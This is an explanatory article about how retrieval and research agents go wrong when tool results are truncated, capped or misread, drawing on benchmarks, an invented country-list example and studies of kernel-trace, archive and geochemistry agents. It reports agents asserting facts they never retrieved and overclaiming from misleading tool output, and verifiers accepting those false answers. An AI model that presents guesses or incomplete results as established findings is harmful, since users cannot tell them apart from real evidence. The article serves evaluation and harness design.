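# How retrieval agents go wrong when they answer from incomplete evidence: extra list items, unchecked claims and misread results

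## How a retrieval agent gathers evidence, and what makes its answer supported

A retrieval agent is a language model that looks things up before it answers. It sends queries to a search tool, reads some of the pages that come back, and repeats this until it writes a reply. Companies often sell these systems as "deep research" agents. People use them for questions that no single page answers, such as which clinical trials of a certain kind began in a given year, or which countries meet several statistical thresholds at once. The reply tends to read well whether or not the agent found what it needed, so judging it requires knowing what text the model received and what it did with that text.

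### The loop and the program that runs it

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenResearcher*, a project that generates training data for such agents, write the process down as a loop. At each step $t$ the model produces some reasoning $r_t$ and an action $a_t$, such as a search query. The environment carries out the action and sends back an observation $o_t$, which is the text of the result. All three then join the history $H$, and the model picks its next step from that history:

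$$r_t, a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(r_t, a_t, o_t)\}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next output. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools and writes its answer. The trajectory is the full record of the run, from question to answer.

The model sends a query and gets back a list of results, each with a title, an address and a few lines of text. It opens a promising page and may search inside it for a name. It then writes a note in its reasoning, for example that one candidate fits the date but not the place, and bases the next query on that note. Li and colleagues give their agents search, open and find tools, and OpenAI offers developers the same three actions in its current web search. The 97,000 or so runs that Li and colleagues generated averaged 53 tool calls, and the longest made 185.

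In this notation, the answer does not depend directly on the web. It depends on the history and on the model's weights, which hold what the model learned in training. A table on a statistics agency's server does not affect the answer until its text enters the history, even if a tool has already fetched it.

The harness, the program around the model that runs its tool calls and returns the results, determines what enters the history. Anyone who tests an agent is therefore testing the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions. The harness sets how many results come back, how much of each the model sees, and how many searches the model may run. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, a test that uses a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave the model five results per search and, to save money, only the first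 512 tokens of each (a token is a word or a piece of one). The documents averaged more than 5,000 words. OpenAI lets developers choose how much result text reaches the model, and by default it also caps the total for a run. With recent versions of Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model writes a short program to filter the results, then reads the program's output instead of the raw results.

These settings can change scores considerably. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, since replaced by newer models, on BrowseComp, a test of facts that are deliberately hard to find. The model answered 45.3% of the questions without the filter and 61.6% with it. Because the model was the same both times, a failure that looks like poor reasoning may come from the harness. A filter that helps on average can presumably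 also remove a row the answer depends on.

### Snippets, opened pages and passages

A snippet is the short preview of a page in a list of results. An opened page is one the agent asked to read in full. Whether the decisive passage reached the model matters more than whether the agent saw a snippet or opened the page. Anthropic's page-reading tool, for instance, truncates pages that exceed a limit set by the developer and does not support pages that a browser has to assemble with JavaScript. A log can therefore show a page as opened even though the decisive passage never reached the model.

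Sometimes a preview does contain the decisive sentence. Chen and colleagues found that, for 86.5% of the questions, at least one document still contained the answer after their 512-token cut. But a text that contains the answer does not necessarily show that it is the answer. For example, a preview may name the right person but leave out the three facts the question uses to identify them.

Li and colleagues measured how much reading helps by tracking "gold" documents, which contain evidence for the correct answer. Runs ended correctly 61.84% of the time when a gold document appeared in the search results, and 86.72% of the time when the agent opened one. Part of that gap is surely selection, since an agent that opens the right page is often working on an easier question. Their other figures also suggest selection. Runs in which the agent never opened a gold document were correct only 7.9%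 of the time, yet when the researchers removed the open tool, the agent still got 43.86% of the questions right. The 7.9% must then largely reflect hard questions on which the agent never found the page.

The comparison of tool sets is better evidence, because the model, the prompt and the search engine stayed fixed. Accuracy was 43.86% with search alone. It rose about 12.5 points, to 56.39%, when the agent could also open pages, and about 6 more, to 62.17%, when it could search within them.

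### What counts as support

An answer is supported when the model has received evidence that every item in it meets every condition in the question. Chen and colleagues held their test questions to nearly this standard, but they required only that the document collection contain the evidence, not that a model had received it. Human annotators marked the text that justified each clue, and if a question described a person by five characteristics, the documents had to confirm all five. Of the 1,005 questions that reached the annotators, 830 passed.

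Whether an answer is supported is a separate question from whether it is true, since an agent can guess correctly and a source can be wrong. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, a test of questions that mostly call for more than a quick lookup, concede that scoring only the final answer cannot separate sound reasoning from a lucky guess. Including links does not guarantee support either, because a cited page may give a country's population but not its vaccination rate, when the vaccination rate was the condition in doubt.

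When a question asks for a list of all the items that qualify, the answer also implies that no others do, and that claim needs evidence about the items left out. Gupta and colleagues describe this as the difference between something that hasn't been found yet and something that doesn't exist. For research agents, Anthropic recommends separate checks for whether the retrieved sources support the claims (groundedness) and whether the answer includes the key facts (coverage).

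When support is missing, it helps to ask what became of the fact that the answer needed. It may have been in any of four states:

- Never retrieved: no tool call fetched it.
- Retrieved but not read: a tool found it, or a page containing it turned up in the results, but the text did not reach the model.
- Read but misused: the text reached the model, which took the wrong year, attached the figure to the wrong country, or ignored it.
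- Asserted with no evidence: the answer relies on the fact although nothing in the run bears on it.

A fact that an agent asserts without evidence is usually one it never retrieved. It gets its own label because the agent filled the gap from memory or by guessing, instead of leaving it open or saying that it could not establish the point. The reader cannot tell the guess from a finding. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *SearchAuditor*, where they sort failed searches by the state of the decisive evidence.

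The states need different fixes. Another search may find a missing fact, but it does little to help an agent that already has the right table and is reading the wrong column. Chen and colleagues separated the two problems in an experiment on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. It answered 35.42% of their questions correctly when it had to search for itself with the stronger of two search engines, and 93.49% when the researchers gave it all the documents that the annotators had approved. People checked the remaining 6.51% and confirmed that the documents were sufficient, so those errors were failures to use the evidence. When GPT-4.1 searched for itself, it made about nine searches per question, and most of its errors came from failing to retrieve the evidence.

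### An invented example

In one DeepSearchQA question, someone choosing small countries for a case study on vaccination asks for a complete list of countries with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. The agent must use the World Bank's 2023 data and leave out countries without an immunization figure for that year. The reply should be a comma-separated list with no other text, so the agent has no room to mention doubts.

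The following run is invented, and so are the countries and their figures, but the question is the same.

The agent queries a data tool for countries in the population range, with their life expectancy. The tool finds 26 rows in alphabetical order but returns only the first 20 to the model. Five of those 20 countries have a life expectancy of 75 or more: Arlenia, Belmora, Cardova, Dorrin and Fenmark. A sixth, Torvania, is in row 23.

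Next the agent opens a page of measles figures for each of the first four countries. Arlenia, Belmora and Cardova meet the threshold. Dorrin's page has separate columns for 2022 (88%) and 2023 (81%), and the agent uses the 2022 figure. It opens no page for Fenmark, but notes that Fenmark is a rich country and so probably above 85%. It then includes all five countries in its answer.

The gold set, the reference list of correct answers, is Arlenia, Belmora, Cardova and Torvania.

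| Country | Measles rate, 2023 | In the gold set | In the answer | Where the error arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arlenia | 94% | yes | yes | no error |
| Belmora | 89% | yes | yes | no error |
| Cardova | 91% | yes | yes | no error |
| Dorrin | 81% | no | yes | Reading the measles page: the 2023 figure was read but misused |
| Fenmark | 79% | no | yes | Writing the note: a passing rate was asserted with no evidence |
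| Torvania | 93% | yes | no | First table: row 23 was retrieved but not read |

If the tool's table had not included Torvania, Torvania's figures would count as never retrieved, but the answer would have been the same. A reader can't tell from the list alone which of the two happened.

Three standard measures put a number on such an answer. Write $S$ for the set of items the agent submitted and $G$ for the gold set. Precision is the share of submitted items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the agent submitted. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

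$$P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.60, \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

If the agent had dropped Dorrin and Fenmark but still missed Torvania, its precision would be 1 and its F1 about 0.86. If it had found Torvania but kept the two wrong countries, its recall would be 1 and its F1 0.80. In this case, removing the wrong countries raises F1 slightly more than adding the missing one.

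None of the three measures takes into account whether the agent's evidence supports its answer. If the agent had guessed Belmora's vaccination rate, as it did Fenmark's, the score would still be 0.67, because Belmora belongs on the list.

For some years, the best-known tests of retrieval agents could not have caught errors like these. BrowseComp's 1,266 questions each have one short answer, which was a sensible choice because, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, single answers make grading easy and objective. But with one answer, F1 can only be 1 or 0, and a list cannot be partly complete. It is also easier to know when to stop, because a candidate that fits every clue normally ends the search. When the task is to list countries, finding a fifth that qualifies doesn't show whether there is a sixth. An agent could therefore do well on BrowseComp without ever having to decide whether a list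 was finished or which doubtful items to leave off it.

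## Tool results that are cut or capped before the model reads them

In the invented run above, the data tool found 26 countries but returned only 20, so Torvania never reached the model. Real harnesses drop evidence in the same way, either to save money or to keep one long result from filling the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. The harm depends mostly on which part is missing and whether the model can detect the cut.

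### From the full result to the model's text

A search tool may limit the number of results it returns. The tools in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) and *LongSearchEval* (2026), two tests of search agents, return at most ten per query. In *LongSearchEval*, the tool gives the model only each result's title, address and domain, with no preview text. When a tool does include previews, their length can vary within a run. The search tool in *ACM* (2026), a system for managing what an agent keeps in its context window, shows 512 tokens of a new document but only 128 of one it has already shown the model.

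Tools often return long pages in pieces. The page reader in *LongSearchEval* returns 3,000 characters by default and never more than 5,000, and the agent gets the next piece by giving a starting position. The agent can read the whole page this way, but a page of 60,000 characters takes at least twelve calls, and the agent has to decide whether to keep going. The prompt in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) explicitly instructs the agent to continue reading a truncated document if it still looks relevant.

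Other harnesses cut at a fixed length. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a limit of 24,000 characters per tool result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a default limit of 25,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*. The tool description doesn't always mention the limit. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) describes its page tool to the model as returning "the complete content", but the harness keeps only the first 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words. The BrowseComp-Plus documents it reads are longer than that on average, and an agent that believes it has the complete page has little reason to look for the rest. The equivalent tool in *ACM* cuts at 8,192 tokens, and its description mentions both the limit and the truncation.

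Some tools return a summary instead of the full page. The page tool in *LiveBrowseComp* summarizes a page according to a goal the agent supplies, and *DeepPlanner* (2025) uses a browsing tool that extracts text relevant to the query. This makes the result much shorter, but the agent has to know in advance what it needs. If it asks for a country's life expectancy, the summary may well leave out the immunization rate in the next column.

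The harness can also save the full result to a file and give the model a short preview and the file's location. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions, points out that cutting a result loses the remaining text, while saving it to a file keeps everything but relies on the model to fetch it. Agents often fail to do so. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool for reading whole documents, its accuracy rose by about eight points, to 43.61%, although it opened fewer than two documents per question. Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, opened about one document for every four questions and gained little more than a point. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, found that agents can compute the right value and still not answer with it when the tool's report is in a file.

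Harnesses also remove text the model has already read. When a run grows long, the harness that Fan and colleagues built replaces old tool results with short stubs. One version let the agent retrieve the originals. That version did better than plain removal in 15 of 32 comparisons, worse in 14, and equally well in three. In more than half of the settings that offered the recall tool, no agent ever used it, so keeping a copy does not ensure that the evidence gets used. However, these were coding tasks, and the model had seen each result once before losing it, so it had less need to go back than an agent that never saw the text.

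*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on office and technical tasks, combined several of these methods. Its harness cut any output at 100,000 characters, stored the original, and let the agent search it or page through it 10,000 characters at a time. Overlong outputs occurred in about 15% to 35% of runs, depending on the model, and most of the 2025 models tested succeeded less often on those runs. Such runs may be harder for other reasons, though the researchers describe many of the tasks as logically simple.

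### Why a cut at a fixed length removes whole fields

Cutting a tool result to three quarters of its length usually removes more of some kinds of information than others. Many tools return JSON, a text format that stores each value under a name, and a given tool generally writes the names in the same order every time. A cut that keeps the first 6,000 characters therefore keeps whatever the tool writes first.

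Suppose a result contains several fields in order, with lengths $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots$, and the harness keeps the first $B$ characters. The number of characters of field $j$ that reach the model is

$$d_j = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(\ell_j,\ B - \sum_{i<j} \ell_i\right)\right)$$

The sum is the length of everything written before field $j$. The formula does not account for what the field contains or whether the question depends on it.

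A tool might return a list of countries followed by a list of measles rates, with a limit of 6,000 characters on the whole result. If the lists are 4,000 and 2,000 characters long, the model receives both in full. If a broader query lengthens the country list to 6,000 characters, the limit cuts off all the measles rates. Shortening both lists by the same proportion would have kept 75% of each.

The cut also removes the closing brackets, so a program can no longer parse the result. A language model can still read the fragment. The abrupt ending is a hint that something is missing, but it doesn't show what.

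### A kernel-trace agent that lost a third of its results

In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) report finding this defect in their own agent. The agent diagnoses faults in computer systems by querying kernel traces, which are detailed records of activity in the core of the Linux operating system. The researchers inject a fault, and the agent has to name the container responsible (a container is a software package that runs isolated from the others). Although the task is very different from web search, the agent gathers evidence through the same loop of tool calls and results.

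Over 720 runs, the agent's tools produced 11,189 results. The harness cut short 3,827 of them, about a third, and each of those became invalid JSON. Many of the cut results contained two lists. Across 742 calls, one list reached the model 4.7% of the time and the other 99.3%. The context window had plenty of room for both, since the largest prompt in all 720 runs took up 5.75% of it.

The list that usually reached the agent showed processes that had started during the trace. A fault in a container that was already running showed up only in the list that was usually cut off. On the two applications tested, the agent scored between 40 and 55 out of 60 on faults that started a new process, and between 0 and 24 out of 60 on faults in containers already running. The researchers had previously attributed this gap to the limits of kernel traces.

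The striking match doesn't show that the cut caused the errors, because faults in running containers could be harder to find anyway. A before-and-after comparison couldn't show this either, because the team added two new analysis tools when it fixed the cut.

#### The controlled experiment

Sehgal and colleagues therefore reintroduced only the defect, keeping the model, tools and task the same, and wrote down their predictions beforehand. They used five recordings of a fault that starts a new process and ran each three times per configuration. The repaired harness shortened results by dropping whole rows. A second configuration restored the fixed-length cut, and a third also reversed the order of the fields so that the cut removed different ones. As a check, they did ten runs with the order reversed and nothing cut. An answer counted only if the agent named the culprit in its answer field.

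| Configuration | Correct | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Findings per computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Fixed-length cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 |
| Cut, fields reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 |
| Fields reversed, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 |

(All columns except the number correct are medians per run.)

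Cutting the tool results made the agent do more work but did not make it less accurate. It made 28% more tool calls with the cut, and 43% more when the fields were also reversed. Computations rose from 18 to 36, but the agent recorded 11 findings either way.

The researchers had predicted that reversing the fields would lower accuracy, because the culprit's list now came last. The cut did remove that list, and the culprit was missing from every listing the model received, but the agent still named it in all 15 runs. The culprit was the busiest process in the trace, with 14% of all kernel events, so it appeared in the first rows of every sorted table the agent built, and a cut doesn't remove the first rows. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that a cut lowers accuracy only when the agent has no other way to find the answer.

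That fits their data, but these runs tested only the easier cases, where the culprit was conspicuous and the agent could find it in several ways. The worst results in the 720 runs came from inconspicuous culprits. Three early attempts to show the loss of accuracy directly had failed because even the repaired agent couldn't find the culprit, so there was no successful run to compare against.

#### The production replay

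A trace from a real deployment with 21 containers is closer to the hard case. The container at fault was one of five Java containers that each produced about 1.4% of kernel events, and it was already running when the trace began. The listing that would have revealed it was 33,370 characters long, but the limit was 6,000. Truncation kept 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the late list.

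The team then fixed the delivery of tool results, gave the agent more steps, and ran the same trace and prompt with and without the cut. The repaired agent named the right service in three of six runs, compared with none of five when the results were cut.

All three successes were among the six repaired runs, which is the expected direction, but eleven runs on a single trace is a small sample. If the cut made no difference, this would still happen about 12% of the time. The other three repaired runs failed for reasons unrelated to lost data, so delivering the evidence was not enough to guarantee success. The researchers treat the effect on accuracy as an open question and plan a larger experiment.

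Cutting a tool result probably harms a retrieval agent more when it removes an obscure item than a well-known one. A famous person or a large country appears on many pages, so an agent that loses one mention will often find another, but a minor entry in a long table may appear nowhere else.

#### Why such losses go unnoticed

In a separate replay of 864 recorded results, Sehgal and colleagues found that only 2.5% of calls went over the limit, far below the share in the 720 runs, presumably because the workload was different. The limit mainly affected tools that list things. It broke half of the process listings but only 1% of the short summaries. A developer checking a random sample of calls could easily miss a problem that an agent compiling a list encounters repeatedly.

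Logs often don't show whether a result was cut, because they tend to record only the text that reached the model. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding harnesses, tested a limit of 100,000 bytes against one of 30,000 and called the result inconclusive. The logs had kept only 2,000-character previews, so the researchers could not tell whether the smaller limit had ever cut anything.

Later stages of a run can lose evidence too. The kernel-trace agent splits its investigation among several workers, each with a limited number of steps. In one set of 554 workers, about half stopped at the limit, and 98 passed nothing on to the stage that writes the verdict. At that stage, a missing report looks the same as a search that found nothing.

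Sehgal and colleagues read the code of seven agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses, to find out whether other software has the same defect. Two cut tool output by position. The langchain-core library keeps the first 500 characters, and smolagents deletes the middle of anything over 20,000. Three don't cut tool output at all, so only the context window limits its length, and one cuts only its own diagnostic records. The remaining framework has a tool for shell commands that cuts output by whole lines and marks the cut. Reading the code doesn't show how often these cuts happen in use.

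### Capped results that look complete

A cut result that looks complete can mislead more than one that is visibly broken. The invented table of 20 countries was well formed, and nothing in it showed that six rows were missing.

Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a real case of this in a research assistant for the archive of the Pilsudski Institute in New York. One of the assistant's tools finds documents by date and returns at most 20. For 1920, the archive held 4,772 matching documents, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)". The search worked as designed, but the formatter, the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for the model, left out the limit. For 90 years, the archive held more documents than one search could return.

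Jeffries found other defects of the same kind. A tool for searching inside a document examined only the first million characters, but when it found nothing, its output read "Searched the FULL text". In one document, the search term began 72 characters past the limit. Another formatter presented estimated page numbers as exact, but reviewers caught this before release. The archive also numbered documents and page scans separately without labeling the numbers, and nearly every document number was also the number of an unrelated scan. An agent in production had cited the wrong item as a result.

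#### What agents claimed

To measure the effect, Jeffries wrote 40 pairs of texts, ten for each defect. Both texts in a pair reported the same tool result, but one had the misleading wording and the other supplied the missing information, for example "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered a question from each text five times, for 1,200 answers in total. Two models graded the answers against lists of forbidden claims written in advance, and a person settled the few disagreements. An answer overclaimed if it made a claim that the database contradicted or the evidence could not support.

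Eight of the pairs served to refine the grading. The results below come from the other 32, with 120 answers behind each percentage.

| What the misleading text left out | Overclaims, misleading text | Overclaims, clear text |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the document went unsearched | 100% | 8% |
| More items matched than the tool listed | 62% | 0% |
| The page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| The number identified a document, not a scan | 100% | 94% |

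The 62% for capped lists probably understates how many readers would be misled. The grading rules forbade only claims about the whole archive, so they allowed an answer such as "the search found 20 documents", which is true of the search. GPT-5.6 Sol gave that answer for the year 1920 and passed, but someone who had asked how many documents the archive holds from that year would very likely take 20 as the total.

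Labels barely helped with the identifiers. The question asked for a scan number, and the tool output contained only a document number. Even with the clear text, only 7 of 120 answers mentioned that the scan number was missing.

#### What verifiers accepted

Developers often add a verifier, a second model that checks the answer against the evidence. A verifier catches this kind of error only if it has better evidence than the agent had. Jeffries wrote a false answer for each case and gave it to three verifiers with either the misleading or the clear text. For three defects (search range, list length and estimated pages), the verifiers accepted the false answer all 90 times with the misleading text and rejected it all 90 times with the clear text. When the false answers came from the agents themselves, verifiers given the misleading text accepted between 92% and 95% of them for the same three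 defects.

In a sense the verifiers did their job, because the false answers did agree with the text. A further test used 46 false answers from the agents and varied both the evidence and the question:

| Question to the verifier | Accepted with tool output alone | Accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence support the answer? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

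Asking the verifier whether an answer was correct helped only when it also had the facts. When it had the facts but was asked only whether the answer was supported, it still accepted most of the false answers, since it could reasonably take the question to mean supported by the tool output.

The experiment was a stress test, so its percentages don't measure how agents perform in ordinary use. Jeffries built the cases around known defects in one system. Each model had to answer from one tool result, while a real agent could have searched again. The clear texts also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so some of the improvement may come from those instructions rather than the added facts.

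Similar defects exist elsewhere. Jeffries wrote a short prompt for having a coding agent compare every formatter's output with what the code did. Using it on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, turned up a tool that reported a message as not found when the tool had checked only recent history and the message was older. The project has since accepted a fix.

### How agents react to truncation notices

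If the output mentions the cut, the agent can act on it. The best figures on how often such notices appear come from coding agents. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) examined 600 published runs containing 56,164 tool results. Truncation notices appeared in 518 of the results, fewer than 1%, but these were spread over 367 of the runs.

In 468 cases the notice came with advice on how to recover, such as narrowing the query with a text search. The agent's next action was a narrower query in 76.9% of those cases, compared with 44.0% after the 50 notices without advice. No agent repeated, unchanged, the command that had produced the long output.

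Advice probably helps, but this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The 44.0% amounts to 22 cases. Nobody assigned the notices at random, so the two groups may also differ in the harness, the model or the kind of command. The runs also don't show whether the agents recovered the missing output.

These were also not search tasks. A coding agent that loses part of a file can often search for the function it needs by name. An agent that is missing six rows of a table can't tell which countries are in them, so it needs the next page, and a narrower query may not help much.

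### Safer ways to shorten a result

Harnesses have to shorten some results, and each way of doing it has its own remedy.

| Method | What the model may miss | What makes it safer |
|---|---|---|
| Cut at a character count | Every field after the cut | Cut between records and keep some of each field |
| Limit on the number of items | Every item past the limit | Give the true total and a way to get the next page |
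| Search of part of a text | Matches in the rest | State which part the tool searched |
| Summary written for a goal | Facts outside the goal | Keep the original within reach |
| Full result in a file | Anything the agent doesn't open | Describe the file's size and contents in the preview |

Sehgal and colleagues fixed this by cutting results only between rows. When they replayed their 864 results through the new method, none broke, and every field kept some of its records. But this still produces tidy, incomplete tables like the one that was missing Torvania, so the model also needs a line such as "Rows 1 to 20 of 26, in alphabetical order; request row 21 for the rest." The agent can then tell from the total that its list is unfinished and use the row number to request the remaining rows.

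Anthropic similarly recommends that developers offer paging, filtering and ways to request a range, and that they include instructions to the agent on what to do next when a tool truncates its output. Joshi proposes a testable rule that every result the model sees should be limited in size and never empty, and that the full output should stay retrievable. When a tool has no output, it should return a message such as "completed with no output", because a model can mistake an empty result for a failure.

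When a question has a single answer, it also helps to choose which text to keep by relevance instead of position. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), agents use each section's heading and a 25-token extract that matches the query to decide which section of a document to read. Without the extracts, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 points on three document collections, and the agents made more calls without recovering the lost accuracy. Longer previews don't always help. *SEEDS* (2026) compared previews showing the first 30 and the first 60 tokens of a passage. The longer ones raised accuracy from 35.2% to 37.6% on the question set HotpotQA but lowered it from 39.2% to 32.4% on another, 2Wiki. Choosing text by relevance is of limited use for list questions, because every qualifying row is relevant and the agent needs all of them.

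The results on identifiers suggest that better wording won't fix everything. Jeffries recommends having the tools check identifiers, so that a tool expecting a scan number rejects a document number.

Developers can catch many of these faults without running a model. A test can feed a formatter a result that is too long and check that the output still parses, keeps every field and gives the true total. In live runs, the harness should log the length of each original result and every cut it makes. Without that record, a developer investigating a wrong answer can't tell whether the model overlooked the evidence or never received it.

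## Misreading the results that did arrive

Even when the evidence is available, a retrieval agent may read the less suitable of two copies, miscopy a number, attach a fact to the wrong subject, or treat an empty search as proof that something doesn't exist. On the open web, researchers can rarely tell exactly what evidence the agent had when it answered.

### Agents that read their own file instead of the report

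PHREEQC, a geochemistry program that simulates chemical reactions in water, avoids this problem because the same input always produces the same output. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* re-ran all 11,007 simulations that its agents had run to find out what each one had printed. The researchers could then locate the error in a run without asking a person or another model to judge it.

Each of the 158 multiple-choice questions describes a simulation and asks for a quantity from its output, such as the acidity (pH) after a reaction. The researchers dropped 42 faulty questions from an original set of 200. On numeric questions, the wrong options typically differ from the right one only in the last digit, so an agent has to compute the value. Without the simulator, no model scored above 46.2%.

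The agent wrote an input file, ran the simulation in PHREEQC and picked an answer option. In one setup, the harness pasted the simulator's report into the tool result, cutting the middle if the report exceeded 100,000 characters. In the other, the agent received an index of the report's sections and had to open the lines it wanted. Agents could also have PHREEQC write chosen quantities to a separate file, which gave the same results as the report but with more digits. The report used the same precision as the answer options.

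When given only the index, GPT-5.4 didn't open the report in 42% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53% and GPT-5.2 in 60%. In most runs, the three GPT models read the file they had defined themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't open the report in about a tenth of its runs. Newer models have since replaced all four.

#### Computing a value, seeing it and answering with it

The researchers split each run on the 137 numeric questions into three stages. Let $p$ be the share of runs in which one of the agent's simulations printed the correct value. Of those runs, $s$ is the share in which that value reached the agent, and $c$ is the share of the remainder in which the agent answered with it. Then

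$$\text{accuracy} = p \cdot s \cdot c + u$$

where $u$ is the share of runs that ended correctly although the agent never saw the correct value, usually because it guessed or picked the nearest option.

| Model and setup | Computed the value ($p$) | Saw it, if computed ($s$) | Answered with it, if seen ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, report pasted in | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1, index only | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
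| GPT-5.2, report pasted in | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, index only | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4, report pasted in | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, index only | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |

For GPT-5.2, the product of the three rates falls from about 0.60 to about 0.47, mostly because of the drop in the last column. The agent computed the right value nearly as often as before but answered with it less often. GPT-5.4 had the same trouble with reading, but it also computed the right value more often when it had the index, so its overall accuracy barely changed, which hid the problem.

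These were separate runs, so the agents might have configured different simulations in the two setups. To rule this out, the researchers took GPT-5.2's runs on 131 questions, stopped each at its first successful simulation, and continued it from there in both setups. The agent could read files and answer but could not run the simulator again. Over three repeats, it answered 280 of 393 correctly (71.2%) with the report pasted in and 243 (61.8%) with the index, a loss of 9.4 points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). Both continuations began with identical files, so this is good evidence that the way the harness delivered the report caused the loss.

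#### The 2.75065 example

One question asks for the pH of pure water after a small addition of sulfuric acid. The options are 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745.

GPT-5.1 wrote an input file that requested a separate output file containing the pH. The simulation ran, and the agent received an index that pointed to the relevant section of the report. It never opened the report and instead read the pH from the separate file, which gave 2.75065. To three decimal places, that rounds to 2.751, the value in the report, but GPT-5.1 answered 2.750.

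Agents sometimes cut off a number's extra digits instead of rounding. In a typical case, the model writes that 2.75065 "rounds to 2.750". When a value rounded to the right option but truncated to a wrong one, GPT-5.2 chose the truncated option in 26 of 35 runs, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, GPT-5.4 in 15 of 31, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35. In all 60 GPT cases, the number came from the agent's own file. The GPT models made the mistake more often when the wrong option matched the number's opening digits exactly (72%) than when the two were in different notations (39%), which suggests that they were matching digits instead of doing arithmetic.

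#### Why naming the file helped and a rounding rule did not

The researchers added an instruction that explained the rounding rule and told the agent not to truncate, but it did not consistently improve accuracy. This suggests that poor rounding was not the whole problem. With the instruction, GPT-5.2 still left the report unopened in 55% of runs and chose the truncated option in 17 of 25 cases. Its accuracy was 3.8 points lower than in a fresh run without the instruction, while GPT-5.1's was 2.8 points higher.

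Another instruction named the report as the authoritative source and told the agent to copy the value exactly as printed. Both models then opened the report in nearly every run, and once they had seen the correct value, they answered with it about 99% of the time. GPT-5.2 returned to roughly the accuracy it had with the report pasted in. GPT-5.1 gained about eight points but stayed about five below that level.

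Under the rounding rule, the agent still had to convert the number, and it got the conversion wrong. Telling a model to round helps little if it describes truncation as rounding. With the report open, the agent had nothing to convert, because it read 2.751 and 2.751 was one of the options. The instruction also warned against the agent's own files and gave a reason, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the wording mattered. But pasting in every report that fit, with no instruction, worked almost as well.

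Bad rounding also doesn't explain the whole loss. When the researchers counted every truncated answer as correct, GPT-5.1 still scored 8.5 points lower with the index. Sometimes it answered with a quantity from its own file that was different from the one in the question. In another run, an agent mistook the final amount of a mineral for the amount that had dissolved, much as the agent in the invented vaccination example used the wrong year's column.

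The size of the loss depends on how close together the answer options are. In a version without options, where the grader accepted small differences, GPT-5.4 skipped the report on 97 of 145 questions and got 57% of those right, compared with 65% when it opened the report. The most common error was setting up the simulation badly, rather than misreading. The person who wrote the questions reviewed 55 of GPT-5.4's mistakes and traced 35 to bad setup and 12 to a correct value that the agent had but didn't use.

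Even so, the mistake is worth looking for in web research, where an agent often has both a source table and its own notes on it. If the notes are shorter and easier to reach, the agent may well answer from them and repeat any mistake it made when writing them.

### Wrong details, wrong subjects and forced matches

In *SciExplore*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave research agents 103 tasks written by scientists, such as tracing a protein through several databases or filling in a comparison table from many papers. The best system, a 2025 version of OpenAI's deep research agent, scored 49.39%. The researchers also published a few failed runs, which illustrate errors but don't show how common each one is.

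In one task, an agent had to make a table of studies that used a weak electric current to stimulate a region of the brain, including the sample size of each. According to the abstract of one paper, 20 people were assigned to the groups, but only 18 finished, as the paper states further down. The agent opened the right paper but entered 20. A check that only looked for the number in the paper would have passed this entry.

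Sometimes an agent uses a correct detail that belongs to the wrong person or thing. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) studied this error in office assistants, which might choose the right email tool but write to the wrong Alex. Agents that acted directly never picked the wrong tool, but they picked the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs. Ordinary error rates are probably lower, because the researchers chose tasks with confusable names, and some tasks had no single right target. Agents that had to settle on a target before acting never picked the wrong one, but they finished fewer tasks because they stopped to ask.

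A retrieval agent faces the same difficulty when two people share a name, and its tools may hide the problem. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) points out that a lookup that returns only the first match gives the same output whether one record fits or two, unless it also gives the total number of matches. Liang and colleagues list attaching facts to the wrong entity as a root cause of failed searches.

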